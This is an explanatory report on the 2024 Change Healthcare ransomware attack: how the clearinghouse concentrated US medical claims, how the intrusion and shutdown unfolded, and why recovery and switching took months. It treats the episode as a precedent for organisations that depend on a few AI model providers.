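# The Change Healthcare ransomware attack as a precedent for the failure of a shared AI provider

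## What did Change Healthcare do, and why did so many depend on it?

Change Healthcare is an American company that carries medical bills and related messages between those who provide care and those who pay for it. On 21 February 2024, criminals encrypted its computers with ransomware, software that locks files so that criminals can demand money to unlock them. Hospitals, doctors' practices and pharmacies across the United States lost billing and payment services for weeks, although nobody had attacked them.

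Many organisations now depend on a few AI companies much as American hospitals and doctors depended on Change Healthcare. A model provider is a company that runs AI models and sells access to them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. A deployer is an organisation that uses a provider's model in its own product or work. If a large model provider stopped operating for weeks, would its deployers fare as those hospitals and doctors did in 2024, and how could they prepare?

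### The path of a claim

A care provider is a hospital, medical practice, pharmacy or laboratory that bills for care. A payer is the insurer or government programme that pays the bill, which is called a claim. A clearinghouse is a company that checks claims and passes them, along with eligibility queries and payment notices, between providers and payers. *United States of America v. UnitedHealth Group Incorporated* (2022), the U.S. Department of Justice's complaint against the sale of Change, sets out the usual sequence. *The Change Healthcare Fiasco* (2024), an article from INFORMS, a professional society for operations research, adds the rules on advance approval. Suppose a patient with a bad knee needs a scan.

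1. Eligibility check. The receptionist runs the patient's insurance card, and the practice's software asks the payer whether the policy covers the patient. The clearinghouse carries the question out and the answer back. The Office of Financial Research (2024), a research office in the US Treasury, likens this to a card processor confirming a customer's bank balance before a sale.
2. Prior authorisation. For some services the payer insists on approving the treatment in advance, and its medical staff decide whether the scan is necessary for that diagnosis. If the practice goes ahead without approval, the payer may refuse the claim. The clearinghouse can carry this request too. Change had a further role here: according to the American Hospital Association's *AHA Letter to House E&C Subcommittee for May 1 Hearing* (2024), it managed the clinical criteria behind a substantial portion of such approvals.
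3. Claim. After the scan the practice sends a claim that states the place of treatment, the diagnosis, the services and the charge. The clearinghouse checks that the claim meets the standard format and forwards it. It does not judge whether the charge is right, because the payer holds the contract that settles that. If the practice's clearinghouse has no direct connection to the patient's payer, it hands the claim to another clearinghouse, a transfer that the industry calls a "hop".
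4. The payer's decision. The payer's software compares the claim with the practice's contract, clinical guidelines and the patient's policy. The first pass takes milliseconds and ends in payment, rejection or a flag for further review. The clearinghouse, as such, has no part in this step, though Change also sold payers software for it.
5. Payment. The payer sends the money. A clearinghouse company may handle the transfer as well, but it need not.
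6. Payment notice. The payer reports what it has paid, and the notice comes back through the clearinghouse. The practice matches it against its accounts and bills the patient for any remainder.

A clearinghouse outage can therefore delay a great deal of money in payments that the clearinghouse itself does not handle. Payers cannot pay claims they have not received, even if they are willing and have the funds and staff to do so.

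INFORMS notes that care providers typically send claims under Medicaid, the public programme for people on low incomes, straight to the state's own system rather than through Change. But the American Hospital Association describes Change as involved in transactions whether the patient has public or private cover. Both accounts can be true if Change handled other steps for Medicaid patients, such as the eligibility check.

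### Why clearing concentrates

Before clearinghouses existed, care providers and payers did this work by paper, fax and telephone. A provider can still connect directly to a payer, but few want to do that for every payer they bill. The Justice Department counted about 5,500 hospitals and 2,400 payers on Change's network. Connecting every hospital to every payer would take 13.2 million links, while connecting them all to one hub takes 7,900. The real saving is smaller because no hospital bills every payer, but it is still very large. By 2022, more than 95% of medical claims went electronically through clearinghouses.

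The Office of Financial Research points to network effects to explain why one hub outgrows the rest: the more parties use the same clearinghouse, the faster it can process a claim and the more useful it is to each of them. A care provider often uses a single clearinghouse and ties it into its billing and records software, so it has reason to choose one that reaches many payers, and payers want one that many care providers already use. Claims can also pass through more than one clearinghouse, which strengthens the effect. More care providers were thought to use Change than any rival, so even a payer with no direct connection to Change received a significant portion of its claims through it. The Justice Department found in UnitedHealth Group's files that the insurance and health services company, which later bought Change, had recognised as early as 2015 that "All Paths Lead to [Change]".

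Change also sold much more than clearing. Change Healthcare's *Insight. Innovation. Transformation*, a company overview from 2021, shows eight lines of service. Claims and payments made up one, and the others included imaging, laboratory work and prescriptions. Some products used data from others. Change Healthcare's *Prospectus*, issued for its public share offering in June 2019, gives the example of a customer that already sends its claims through the network and adds a tool that uses those transactions to improve its billing codes. At the end of 2018, 19 of the 20 largest commercial payers used the company's payment-checking products. The prospectus also reports that Change kept all of its top 50 care providers and top 50 payers in the year to March 2019. This is weaker evidence of loyalty than it sounds, because the company counted a customer as kept if it still brought in any revenue.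 Even so, a hospital that bought several of these services would have had to replace each of them to leave.

The company also grew through acquisitions. Under its earlier name, Emdeon, it bought several billing and claims businesses. One of these, bought in 2014, was a smaller firm called Change Healthcare, whose name it took. In March 2017 it combined with most of the technology division of McKesson, a large healthcare company, in a joint venture. In the prospectus, the company told investors to expect more growth, both from within and through acquisitions.

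### The 2022 merger

UnitedHealth, which owns the largest US health insurer, agreed in January 2021 to buy Change for about $13 billion. The Justice Department, Minnesota and New York sued to stop the purchase in February 2022. The department's main concern was that UnitedHealth could use rival insurers' claims, which ran through Change, to work out how those rivals designed their plans and what they paid. It also argued that UnitedHealth could keep improvements in Change's technology from competitors, and that the merged company would hold over 75% of the market for the software that makes a payer's first check of a claim. By that August, Change had responded to the market-share argument with a plan to sell its own claims-checking business to the investment firm TPG for $2.2 billion if the merger went through (Change Healthcare, 2022).

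The court refused to block the deal. Company filings indexed by CapEdge record the decision on 20 September 2022, and Change's shares left the stock exchange on 3 October.

None of the government's objections to the merger concerned what would happen if the clearinghouse stopped working. The Kenan Institute's *Business Resilience and Risk Management* (2024), a commentary from a business research institute at the University of North Carolina, argues that regulators and litigators should raise this kind of risk in merger cases, and blames weak control of consolidation for Change's near-monopoly. The recommendation is sensible, but the merger explains little of the concentration. Change already reported connections to 5,500 hospitals and 900,000 physicians in 2019, when it was still independent. UnitedHealth's own clearinghouse mostly served UnitedHealth's insurer and routed most other claims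 to Change's largest competitor. If the government had won in 2022, Change would have had a different owner, but its clearinghouse would have been about the same size.

### How large was Change?

Writers on the attack have measured Change's size in at least half a dozen ways, with percentages ranging from 6 to 50. The figures differ mostly because they measure different things. The smallest comes from *Testimony of Andrew Witty* (Witty, 2024), the statement that UnitedHealth's chief executive gave to a House subcommittee after the attack.

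| Measure | Who gives it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| 15 billion transactions a year | Change Healthcare | Messages of every kind, including eligibility queries, claims and payment notices |
| 3 billion new claims a year | Justice Department, from a 2019 report to Change's board | Claims that Change added to its stored data |
| About 50% of US medical claims | Justice Department, citing UnitedHealth | Claims that pass through or touch Change's clearinghouse |
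| One in three patient records | American Hospital Association, citing Change | Patient records that Change "touches" |
| $1.5 trillion a year | Change Healthcare | Dollar value of claims |
| $2 trillion a year, or 44% of US health spending | American Hospital Association | "Payments" that Change processes |
| About 6% of all payments | Witty | Payments that Change itself processes |

Judging by the first two rows, there were about five messages for every claim, which fits the sequence of steps above. Several accounts count messages as claims. INFORMS and the Kenan Institute, for example, both report 15 billion claims, which would be about 45 a year for every person in the country.

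The figure for patient records probably describes the exchange of clinical records, not billing. According to the prospectus, the network handled clinical records for over 112 million patients, more than a third of the population. On its website, Change Healthcare attributes the records it handles to its "clinical connectivity solutions", the part of the business that moves medical information between clinicians. Its claims data covered more people, 211 million patients since 2012, according to the Justice Department.

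The dollar figures are harder to reconcile, but $1.5 trillion a year is better supported than $2 trillion. A brief from the Office of Financial Research states that Change handles $2 trillion in claims a year, and on the next page that it normally processes roughly $375 billion a quarter, which adds up to $1.5 trillion a year. The $2 trillion comes from an American Hospital Association letter, which refers to payments rather than claims and gives no source. The $375 billion comes from a 2021 Change brochure and is exactly a quarter of the $1.5 trillion in Change's other overview from that year. Fortune (2024) was still using $1.5 trillion two months after the attack. Growth might explain the gap, since Change had reported only about $1 trillion for the year to March 2018, but the letter doesn't mention growth.

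Another reason to be cautious about the 44% is that it may include charges that were never paid. A claim states what the care provider charges, and the payer then decides what to pay. If Change's totals include any charges that payers later cut or refused, dividing them by national health spending overstates the company's share. The prospectus also overstates this share when it calls $1 trillion about a third of US health spending. It elsewhere puts that spending at $3.6 trillion for 2018, which makes the share 28%.

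Witty's 6% is compatible with the 50% because it describes step five, the movement of money, while the larger figure describes step three. Both sources had reason to mention the figure they did, since Witty was answering for an outage and the hospital lobby was asking Congress for help. The share of claims is the most useful measure for judging how many organisations would suffer if Change stopped, because even a payment that Change doesn't handle can't be made until the claim arrives. That share is also an estimate, from UnitedHealth's own files, and Fortune gives a range of one-third to one-half.

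### Four ways to describe the danger

A single point of failure is a component whose loss stops the whole system because nothing else can replace it in time. The Office of Financial Research gives the example of the Colonial Pipeline, where a cyberattack in 2021 disrupted the US East Coast's fuel supply.

Concentration risk is the added danger created when many organisations depend on the same few suppliers. A fault that would cause minor local problems at a clearinghouse that handles 1% of claims would cause a national emergency at one that handles half of them.

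The Office of Financial Research wavers between calling Change a single point of failure and a potential one. The hesitation is reasonable, because Change was a single point of failure for some of its customers and a severe concentration risk for the country. Other clearinghouses carried the rest of the country's claims, so whether the label fits a given customer depends on whether that customer could switch in time. Some payers accepted claims only through Change under exclusive contracts, and for them there was no automatic alternative. A care provider whose payers also took claims from other clearinghouses could switch, but doing so was costly and slow.

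In a cascading failure, one organisation's failure causes others that depend on it to fail. When the clearinghouse stops, for example, a medical practice receives no money and cannot pay its staff. In a common-cause failure, several systems fail together because they share a component or a fault, without one causing another to fail. Two billing firms that have never dealt with each other both stop on the same morning because both send their claims through Change. A practice that had hired the second firm as a backup for the first would have lost both, and a deployer with contracts at two model providers could lose both if they ran their models in the same data centre.

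## How did the attack happen, and why did recovery take so long?

Change's services stopped on 21 February 2024 because criminals encrypted its systems and UnitedHealth then disconnected Change's data centres to keep the infection from spreading. The disconnection shut down whatever the criminals had left running.

### Nine days inside the network

Witty told Congress that on 12 February criminals used stolen login details to enter a Citrix portal, which lets staff reach their work computers remotely. The portal did not have multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity in addition to a password, such as a code sent to a phone. The criminals then moved from system to system and copied data. They launched the ransomware on the morning of 21 February, nine days after they broke in.

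Care providers suing over the attack allege that the login belonged to a low-level employee and had turned up in a group chat where criminals advertise stolen credentials, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *In re* (2025). These are allegations, not findings, because Judge Donovan Frank was deciding which of the providers' claims could go forward, and a judge at that stage takes the plaintiffs' version of events as true. It is unclear how the login got into the chat, according to the same court's *In re* (2025) in the patients' case, decided the same day.

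The criminals allegedly used that one login to create accounts with administrators' powers, then used those to install malicious tools and "backdoors", hidden ways of getting back in if the company blocked the first one. They also copied terabytes of data. Change noticed none of this until the encryption began. The plaintiffs blame the lack of several safeguards besides the second login check, including monitoring and barriers between systems.

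The group called itself ALPHV or BlackCat, and the Office of Financial Research describes it as linked to Russia. UnitedHealth initially suspected a different kind of attacker. *Crapo Statement at Hearing on Change Healthcare Cyberattack* (Crapo, 2024), by the senior Republican on the Senate Finance Committee, quotes an early description of the attacker as "a suspected nation-state associated" threat.

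The portal was still unprotected 16 months after UnitedHealth bought Change because UnitedHealth was still updating outdated security systems to meet its own standards, according to *Change Healthcare Attack* (DeFreitas, 2024), a report on the Senate hearing. Some UnitedHealth shareholders instead blame haste in an amended complaint filed on 7 August 2026, which draws on accounts from former insiders (Tozzi and Voreacos, 2026, *UnitedHealth Investor Suit Alleges Security, Governance Lapses*). One of these insiders was Change's director of risk management from 2017 to 2023, according to *UnitedHealth Shareholder Lawsuit* (Potter, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the company. This witness alleges that UnitedHealth rushed to combine Change with Optum, its health services arm, so that the government's appeal could not undo the merger, and that the rush left Change's systems exposed.

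UnitedHealth declined to comment on the complaint. The witness is anonymous and had left that post before the attack. Witty said the malware never reached Optum, so the two networks cannot have been completely merged. The allegation could still be true, because a company can rush to combine staff and products while neglecting an old portal. But an unfinished security upgrade is enough to explain the gap, and the allegation about motive needs much better evidence.

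### The decision to disconnect

When the encryption began, UnitedHealth did not know how the criminals had got in, so it could not block their point of entry. Witty testified that the company instead immediately cut connections to Change's data centres. He called this extremely disruptive but right, and reported no evidence that the malware had spread to Optum, UnitedHealth's insurance business or any outside organisation. As chief executive, he had an interest in that conclusion, but infections at hundreds of hospitals would have been hard to hide.

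Change could not work as a clearinghouse while disconnected, because the links that might have carried malware to hospitals and insurers also carried their claims. Witty said the shutdown covered "many" of Change's environments, while Crapo told senators that Change disconnected all of its systems. A practice was unable to send claims whether the criminals had locked the system it used or UnitedHealth had disconnected it.

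After the disconnection, UnitedHealth had to be confident that Change's systems were clean before it reconnected them to anyone else's. That takes longer than unlocking the files, which would not have been enough to restore service.

UnitedHealth argued that any failure to protect private data had not caused the shutdown. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota rejected this argument for now, reasoning that proper security would have prevented the intrusion and so the need for a shutdown. It also let the care providers pursue a claim that some of Change's contracts promised prompt warning before any disruption to service, and that Change told them only after the platform was down. Whatever the contracts require, it is hard to see how UnitedHealth could have warned thousands of customers before the shutdown without giving the malware more time to spread. Such a clause helps customers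 prepare for planned maintenance but would not have helped much on 21 February.

### Why Change had to rebuild

A company with good backups can often recover from ransomware by wiping the infected machines and loading clean copies of its data. Change had backups, but according to the Office of Financial Research, it had not properly isolated them from the rest of the network, and the breach affected them too. The care providers allege that the criminals disabled both the main data and the backup.

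They also allege that a separate backup would have made the shutdown unnecessary, which seems too strong. UnitedHealth disconnected the data centres because it did not know where the criminals had entered. An intact backup would not have revealed the entry point, but it would have shortened the repair.

Without them, UnitedHealth rebuilt Change's technology from scratch. Its teams replaced thousands of laptops, changed login credentials, added servers, and rebuilt the data-centre network and core services. Witty said that this took weeks and would normally have taken many months. UnitedHealth probably chose to rebuild rather than clean the old machines because the attackers had had administrator access for nine days. They could have left ways back in, and finding all of them is slow and uncertain.

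Recovery was slow even though Change had no shortage of skilled help. By the afternoon of 21 February, experts from Google, Microsoft, Cisco and Amazon were on their way to Change's command centre in Nashville, where they joined teams from the security companies Mandiant and Palo Alto Networks.

Poor preparation better explains the slow recovery. The Office of Financial Research found that Change lacked a recovery plan with well-rehearsed procedures. Senator Ron Wyden, who chaired the Senate hearing, called the company's recovery plans "woefully inadequate", according to ADA News' *UnitedHealth CEO testifies at Senate cyberattack hearing*. The Office of Financial Research also says that Change's growth through acquisitions "may have contributed", because systems from different companies are hard to integrate and the work draws resources away from security planning. This is plausible given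 Change's history, but the office does not identify any system that took longer to restore for this reason.

The attack also cut Change off from critical information and left it unable to communicate with clients. The forecasts that did reach care providers kept changing. Providers say the company first told them that the outage would last "at least through the day", and later that medical claims would start to flow again in the week of 18 March. A practice will wait out a one-day loss of billing, but it will start looking for another clearinghouse if it expects to lose a month.

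The care providers also sued over these forecasts. The judge dismissed the forecast claims brought under Minnesota law, but allowed claims under the consumer protection laws of Florida, Illinois and New Jersey to continue.

Financial companies plan for much shorter interruptions. A recovery time objective is the longest outage that an organisation has decided it can accept. The Office of Financial Research gives a standard objective of two hours or less for major central counterparties, the firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Change prioritised its pharmacies and still took 15 days to get nearly all of them working again.

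### What the ransom achieved

UnitedHealth paid the criminals a $22 million ransom. Witty told senators that he had ordered the payment (Southwick, 2024, *Senators grill UnitedHealth CEO on Change Healthcare cyberattack*). A victim who pays a ransom like this usually hopes to get a key that unlocks the encrypted files and to have the stolen copies destroyed. Witty told the House that protecting people's health information had been the overriding priority.

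Witty testified that, even after UnitedHealth paid, there was no guarantee that ALPHV or others had not kept copies of the data. According to the ruling by the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, the patients allege that ALPHV did not destroy the data and that one of its affiliates still has it. They also allege that a ransomware group has confirmed holding four terabytes of it, posted screenshots and tried to extort more money. ADA News reports that files with health information were up for about a week on the dark web, a part of the internet that ordinary browsers do not reach.

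It is less clear whether paying the ransom helped restore service. In his written testimony, Witty credits the recovery to the rebuild and does not mention a decryption key. He also warns that UnitedHealth would need several more months to work out whose data the criminals had taken, partly because the attack had compromised the files holding it. If UnitedHealth did receive a working key, it evidently still had to rebuild, since the key would only have unlocked machines it could no longer trust.

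### When did service return?

Change's services came back at very different speeds. The figures for 7 March and 1 May come from Witty, and the figure for 30 August comes from the Office of Financial Research. The other two dates come from UnitedHealth.

| Date in 2024 | Time since the attack | State of the service |
|---|---|---|
| 7 March | 15 days | 99% of the pharmacies that had used Change before could process claims |
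| Late March | About a month | The largest claims systems were online again |
| 1 May | 10 weeks | Change's payment processing was at about 86% of its earlier level, and medical claims across the country were "near normal" |
| 30 August | 6 months | Change was still trying to restore some services |
| November | 9 months | UnitedHealth declared the clearinghouse services restored |

The pharmacy figure counts customers who were able to send claims, not the claims they sent. The payments figure counts Change's own work, so it is the best guide to how far Change itself had recovered by May.

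The "near normal" figure for medical claims is the easiest to misread because it covers claims across the whole health system, including those that care providers had begun to send by other routes. Witty acknowledged this and said that UnitedHealth had itself pushed work to Change's competitors. If every customer had found another clearinghouse, the figure could have reached 100% while Change was still offline.

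A system can also be online for weeks before a particular customer benefits from it, because the customer has to reconnect. If the customer reaches Change through another company's software, that company has to reconnect first. Some customers had moved to a competitor by then and had little reason to return quickly. On 1 May Witty said that a small number of care providers were still suffering and that UnitedHealth was looking for other ways they could submit claims.

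This helps explain why the company and its customers describe the same months differently. UnitedHealth's forecast for the week of 18 March was fairly accurate about when the main systems would come online. The care providers, who judge by whether they could work normally, describe a platform that was unusable for weeks and not fully restored months later. This difference does not completely reconcile the two accounts, though, because the care providers' complaint alleges that Change's systems are still not fully restored. The judge repeated that allegation in December 2025, more than a year after UnitedHealth declared the clearinghouse services restored.

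Customers still had a backlog after they were reconnected. Payers set deadlines for claims, and the care providers allege that payers refused some claims from the weeks of the shutdown as too late.

The same gap between systems working again and customers recovering is now at issue in a contract dispute. UnitedHealth lent money to care providers during the outage. The loan agreement allowed it to ask for repayment after services had resumed and the delayed payments "are being processed". The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota read this as two separate conditions. Change met the first once some of its processing was running again. It had not met the second if, as the care providers allege, some of the delayed payments had not yet entered processing. The judge therefore let all the borrowers in the case pursue their claim that UnitedHealth demanded repayment too early.

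### The stolen data

The criminals took personal data on about 192.7 million people, more than half the US population, according to the company's latest estimate, published by the US health department. It was the largest US healthcare data breach at that time. The plaintiffs say the stolen data included Social Security numbers, insurance and payment details, and medical records. Witty said in May 2024 that the company had not yet seen evidence that the criminals had taken doctors' charts or full medical histories.

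The same group of criminals stole data and caused an outage, but these are separate harms. The theft hurt patients and can't be reversed, while the outage mainly hurt care providers and ended when the service came back. Either can happen without the other. The hospitals and practices that could not bill in March 2024 would have been in the same position if the criminals had stolen nothing. An isolated backup helps to restore a service but does nothing about the copies criminals hold.

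### Investigations and lawsuits

The health department's Office for Civil Rights, which enforces medical privacy rules, opened an investigation in March 2024. Tozzi and Voreacos describe separate criminal and civil inquiries by the Justice Department into UnitedHealth's Medicare practices. Claims Journal's *Judge Rules UnitedHealth Must Face Shareholder Suit by CalPERS* (2026), which reviews the company's legal troubles as of October 2026, mentions no penalty or settlement over the attack.

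That article is mainly about a case brought by California's public pension fund. A judge dismissed most of the case on 30 September 2026, and the surviving part concerns transactions that added $3.3 billion to UnitedHealth's 2024 earnings, not the attack. The former risk director's account appears in the complaint from a different shareholder case.

Nebraska's attorney general also sued Change Healthcare in December 2024, and announced in November 2025 that a judge had refused to dismiss the case (Insurance Journal, *Nebraska Court Allows Data Privacy Lawsuit Against Change Healthcare to Proceed*, 2025).

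Most of the litigation is in Minnesota, where the federal courts have combined the claims of patients and care providers. HIPAA Journal, a publication on medical privacy, counts more than 150 lawsuits there, which were still some way from trial in mid-2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Pretrial Order No. 34* (2026), an agenda for a meeting that June, lists the exchange of written evidence, the questioning of witnesses, and a possible third group of cases for insurance companies. The stolen files are evidence, so the court has approved special security rules for handling them.

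The two rulings of December 2025 show that the law treats the loss of data and the loss of service differently. Both patients and care providers claimed negligence per se, a doctrine under which breaking a protective law can itself count as negligence. The patients' claim survived, but the care providers' claim failed, partly because they had not answered one of the objections to it and partly because the federal health privacy law they cited exists to protect patients. The other law they cited protects consumers and competitors, and the judge held that care providers were neither.

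Care providers that lost service therefore have to rely mainly on ordinary negligence and on their contracts. The judge accepted that an outage is a foreseeable result of poor security, so six providers' negligence claims could continue under Minnesota law. For the other providers, the judge asked for further argument on the laws of their own states.

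## How did the outage reach organisations that were never attacked?

The malware never left Change, so hospitals' and practices' own computers kept working, but the outage still harmed many of them, including Reid Health, a health system in Indiana. Its chief information officer told Becker's Hospital Review, for *1 year later* (2025), that nobody had directly compromised its systems, but that the outage delayed its claims and payments. Reid Health also had to renegotiate some of its contracts with payers. The American Hospital Association, which lobbies for hospitals, concludes in *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Underscores Urgent Need to Strengthen Cyber Preparedness* that the attack affected every hospital in the country, directly or indirectly.

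### Money stopped arriving

Maniya Health, a primary care practice in New Jersey with 40 employees, lost 95% of its revenue overnight, according to O'Reilly's American Medical Association article, *Change Healthcare outage leaves physician practices reeling*. Its doctors were still seeing patients, but its claims no longer reached payers. The practice borrowed nearly $200,000 on a credit line that its chief executive, Omar Maniya, had happened to extend a few days before the attack. It also bought a high-volume printer and sent thousands of paper claims by courier to Medicare and other large payers.

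How long a practice can survive this depends on its reserves and how much income it still receives. In an illustrative example, a practice earns $10,000 a day and spends $9,000. If it loses 70% of its income, it still receives $3,000 a day and must take the other $6,000 from its reserves. Reserves worth 10 days of spending would then last 15 days. The second column of results shows the same practice with a loss as severe as Maniya Health's.

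| Reserves | Lose 70% of income (burn $6,000 a day) | Lose 95% of income (burn $8,500 a day) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days of spending ($90,000) | 15 days | 10.6 days |
| 25 days of spending ($225,000) | 37.5 days | 26.5 days |

A 70% loss is realistic for a badly affected organisation. Researchers at the University of Minnesota found that hospitals that received emergency funding lost an average of 66% of their incoming Medicare revenue over the first six weeks. Larger hospitals typically hold four to ten months of cash, according to the Office of Financial Research, so they could last much longer than the practice in the example. In the same proportions as in that example, four months of cash would last six months.

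The cash shortage continues after the clearinghouse comes back, because payers take time to pay. This delay is harmless in normal times, when each day brings in money for claims sent weeks earlier. In an outage, it makes the shortage start and end later than the outage itself, but the shortage lasts longer than the outage only if payers take longer to pay than they did before.

If the outage lasts 20 days, and payers who used to pay within 15 days now take 45, the practice is short of income for 50 days and needs $300,000 to cover the gap. A reserve of $225,000 would have covered a 20-day shortage with $105,000 left over. Here it runs out 12.5 days early, and the practice has to find another $75,000. Most of the missing income is late rather than lost, but the practice can't use it to pay staff until it arrives.

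Some payers probably took longer to pay claims. Witty told Congress that UnitedHealth's own insurer was paying claims as soon as they arrived, but other insurers might take a month or more, according to *Congressional hearings on the Change Healthcare cyberattack* (2024), a report by HFMA, an association for healthcare finance staff. Payers also had a backlog to work through. At the same hearings, Senator John Barrasso described a Wyoming hospital that had built up 17,000 unsent claims, worth $20 million, in 26 days.

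Practices also received some payments that they could not fully use. The payers behind more than half of Maniya Health's patient visits sent payments without the electronic notices that explain them. Maniya compared these payments to "blank checks" because it could not tell which patient or visit a payment was for, whether the payer had refused other claims, or what the patient still owed. Patients' own share of the bill made up 10–15% of its revenue, and it could not bill them properly without knowing what they owed.

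### Patients waited for approvals

The outage also delayed care at practices that had enough money to stay open. A practice that could not reach a payer for prior authorisation had to postpone the treatment, provide it and risk never being paid, or ask the patient to pay.

In the American Medical Association's *Change Healthcare cyberattack impact* (2024), an informal survey from late March and early April, one physician reported that a patient went two months without a biological drug and her disease flared significantly. The practice could not get approval for the drug, and the patient could not afford the cash price. Another respondent described missed visits because the practice could not check insurance beforehand. Cancer clinics had particular trouble because many of their drugs are expensive and need approval, according to AJMC's *After Cyberattack, Oncology Practices Respond, Adapt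 Amid Calls for Reform*. Pharmacies also could not process the coupons that reduce what patients pay for some medicines. The survey comments illustrate how the harm happened, but they can't be used to estimate how common it was because respondents chose whether to take part.

Payers could have prevented much of this harm without new technology, because they set the approval rule themselves. Insurers in Washington State must have a policy for "extenuating circumstances" that waives the approval requirement when something unforeseen prevents a care provider from asking. On 15 April, nearly eight weeks into the outage, the state's insurance commissioner told them that the attack met this standard and that they had to apply the policy to claims going back to 21 February. The Washington State Office of the Insurance Commissioner's *Third notification regarding Change Healthcare Cybersecurity Event*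 (2024) also reminded insurers that they remained responsible for approvals handled by contractors. A retroactive waiver protects a practice that treated a patient without approval, but it comes too late for a patient whose practice waited.

### Some payers took claims only through Change

Children's National Hospital, in Washington, D.C., had no direct relationship with Change and did not expect the attack to affect it. It then discovered that some of its insurers had exclusive arrangements to accept claims only through Change, according to Axios' *Change Healthcare attack sheds light on industry's weak points*. *Revenue Cycle Management* (2024), an article on urgent care billing, reports that some practices with no Change contract also could no longer file claims with certain payers.

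The outage even cut some customers of rival clearinghouses off from certain payers. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia explained in its *Memorandum Opinion* (2022) on the merger that a care provider and a payer must connect to the same clearinghouse, directly or through intermediaries, to exchange a claim. Some rivals had no direct link to a particular payer and relied on a "hop" through Change. After 21 February, they could still accept claims for that payer but could not deliver them.

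The problem was worst with payers that used Change as a "managed gateway". A gateway collects claims from many clearinghouses and sends them to the payer in a single stream. This saves the payer from maintaining dozens of connections, but it means every claim must pass through the gateway. The Office of Financial Research found that these payers had no automated way to process claims once Change shut down, and that exclusive contracts had kept other clearinghouses from connecting to them.

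On 23 April, Apex, another clearinghouse, was still waiting for Change's guidance on how to reconnect, according to its status messages, which the outage-tracking website IsDown copied in *Change Healthcare Network Interruption* (2024). In the meantime, Apex offered to have its customers' claims printed and mailed.

Managed gateways handled only a small part of the country's claims. UnitedHealth Group's *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2022), a court filing defending its merger with Change, states that the payers using them were mostly small and together accounted for about 3% of US claims in 2020. It also names five large insurers that did not connect to Change at all. The companies wanted to show that customers could easily avoid Change, so they had reason to play down its importance. But the government's economist agreed that payers usually used several clearinghouses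 and that managed gateways were the exception. Even so, the national figure understates the exposure of a practice where half the patients were insured by a payer that used a managed gateway.

### Exclusive contracts and the waiver

Exclusivity clauses affected many more organisations than managed gateways did. The Office of Financial Research states that Change had exclusivity clauses in its contracts with more than one-third of its clients. One of the office's sources, Wyden's opening statement at the Senate hearing, makes a different claim, that exclusive contracts "prevented more than one third of providers from switching clearinghouses" (Senate Finance Committee, 2024). The claims differ because clients include payers as well as care providers, and a client with such a clause may have had other reasons not to switch. The figure is good evidence that exclusivity was common, but it does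 not show how many care providers would have switched without it.

Some of these clauses restricted care providers directly. *Senator Hassan Calls for Consumer Notifications, Secures Commitment for Improved Contract Terms*, from Senator Maggie Hassan's office, describes terms that forbade them from using another company's claims or payment system alongside Change's. Some hospitals therefore had no backup when the attack came. Waiving the clause afterwards let them start looking for an alternative, but they had already lost the chance to set one up before the attack.

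Change waived its exclusivity clauses, and the Office of Financial Research suggests that pressure from insurance regulators may have been part of the reason. Not all customers benefited quickly. On 15 April, Washington's insurance commissioner still knew of insurers that were "either unwilling or unable" to let care providers use anyone but Change or its affiliates. On 1 May, Witty promised Hassan that UnitedHealth would waive the terms in current contracts and change future ones. Two months later, Senator Wyden's office (2024) complained in a letter that UnitedHealth's messages had left care providers in Oregon confused about whether they were free to leave. As of 27 June, a pathology practice in Bend, Oregon, was still not receiving payments.

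### Billing firms and software vendors

Indirect dependence means relying on a supplier's supplier, often without knowing it. Many practices never deal with a clearinghouse themselves. They send claims through a billing firm or the vendor of their patient-records software, and that company chooses the clearinghouse.

John Burke, an oncologist in Colorado, recalls hearing on 21 February that athenaOne, the software his practice used to schedule patients, was not working. It had failed before, but this time it stayed down. The staff learned only later that the attack on Change was the cause. They had to find other ways to book appointments, and the practice took about six weeks to get closer to normal. Burke does not explain why a scheduling program needed a clearinghouse, but it may have been because practices often check a patient's insurance when they book a visit.

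Practices like Burke's depended on their software vendor to move their claims to another clearinghouse. UnitedHealth and Change had told the court in 2022 that such vendors often connect to several clearinghouses and can quickly move claims between them, and gave athenahealth, which makes athenaOne, as an example. These practices should therefore have been among the easiest to rescue, but the vendor decides whether and when to make the move, and its customers have to wait. In a follow-up survey by the American Medical Association in late April, 32% of respondents who had not switched clearinghouses said their records or practice software did not support it. One wrote that the vendor would have to rewrite its software and was "not in a hurry".

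Another respondent said Medicare and other insurers were asking for electronic claims again because Change was back, but the platform their practice used would not be online for months.

### Replacing Change took too long

At the merger trial, Change's executives said customers could easily leave. One testified that setting up a new connection could take as little as 60 to 90 days, or less if the customer already had another one. The Mayo Clinic, a large hospital group, had moved to a rival in under a week. Two other health systems described a harder process, but the merging companies called their experience unrepresentative because both systems had bought Change's billing software along with the connection. Large hospitals often customise such software, so when they switch they have to configure the replacement and retrain staff.

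In the cash example, the practice with the larger reserves runs out of money after 37.5 days, so even a 60-day switch, which is quick for an ordinary business decision, would take too long. Thousands of customers were also trying to switch at once in 2024, which probably made the wait longer. Maniya Health needed weeks of round-the-clock work to connect to three replacement clearinghouses, and in April its revenue was still only about 85% of its pre-outage level.

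Enrolment causes part of the delay. Apex warned its customers that a care provider may have to register again with each payer before it can receive electronic payment notices by a new route. John Riggi of the American Hospital Association told Becker's Hospital Review that some types of transaction allow only one registration with each health plan. A hospital that has paid for a second clearinghouse may therefore be unable to register both for the same transaction in advance, and would have to change its registration during the emergency.

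Switching also costs money at a time when a practice has little. One respondent to the American Medical Association's first survey put the cost of setting up a backup clearinghouse at about $10,000, and others complained that clearinghouses were charging more because of the crisis. Among respondents to the second survey who had not switched, 54% gave the time required as a main barrier, 36% cited payers' incompatible systems or exclusive contracts, and 25% said switching was too expensive. These are informal surveys, mostly of small practices, but the reasons match those in the individual cases.

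Providers that switched to a new clearinghouse could still go unpaid. One practice received 9,000 denials when it switched. The Federation of American Hospitals, an industry group, told Congress that adjusting to new clearinghouses had led to much higher rates of rejected claims, according to HFMA. Staff then had to find the reason for each rejection and resubmit the claim or appeal.

Waiting for Change to return was also risky, because a connection works only if the payer reconnects too. The Washington State Hospital Association (WSHA) reported that many payers were still unwilling to reconnect even after Change had regained most of its functions. Their caution was reasonable, since criminals had recently controlled the network, but it prolonged the outage for everyone who billed them.

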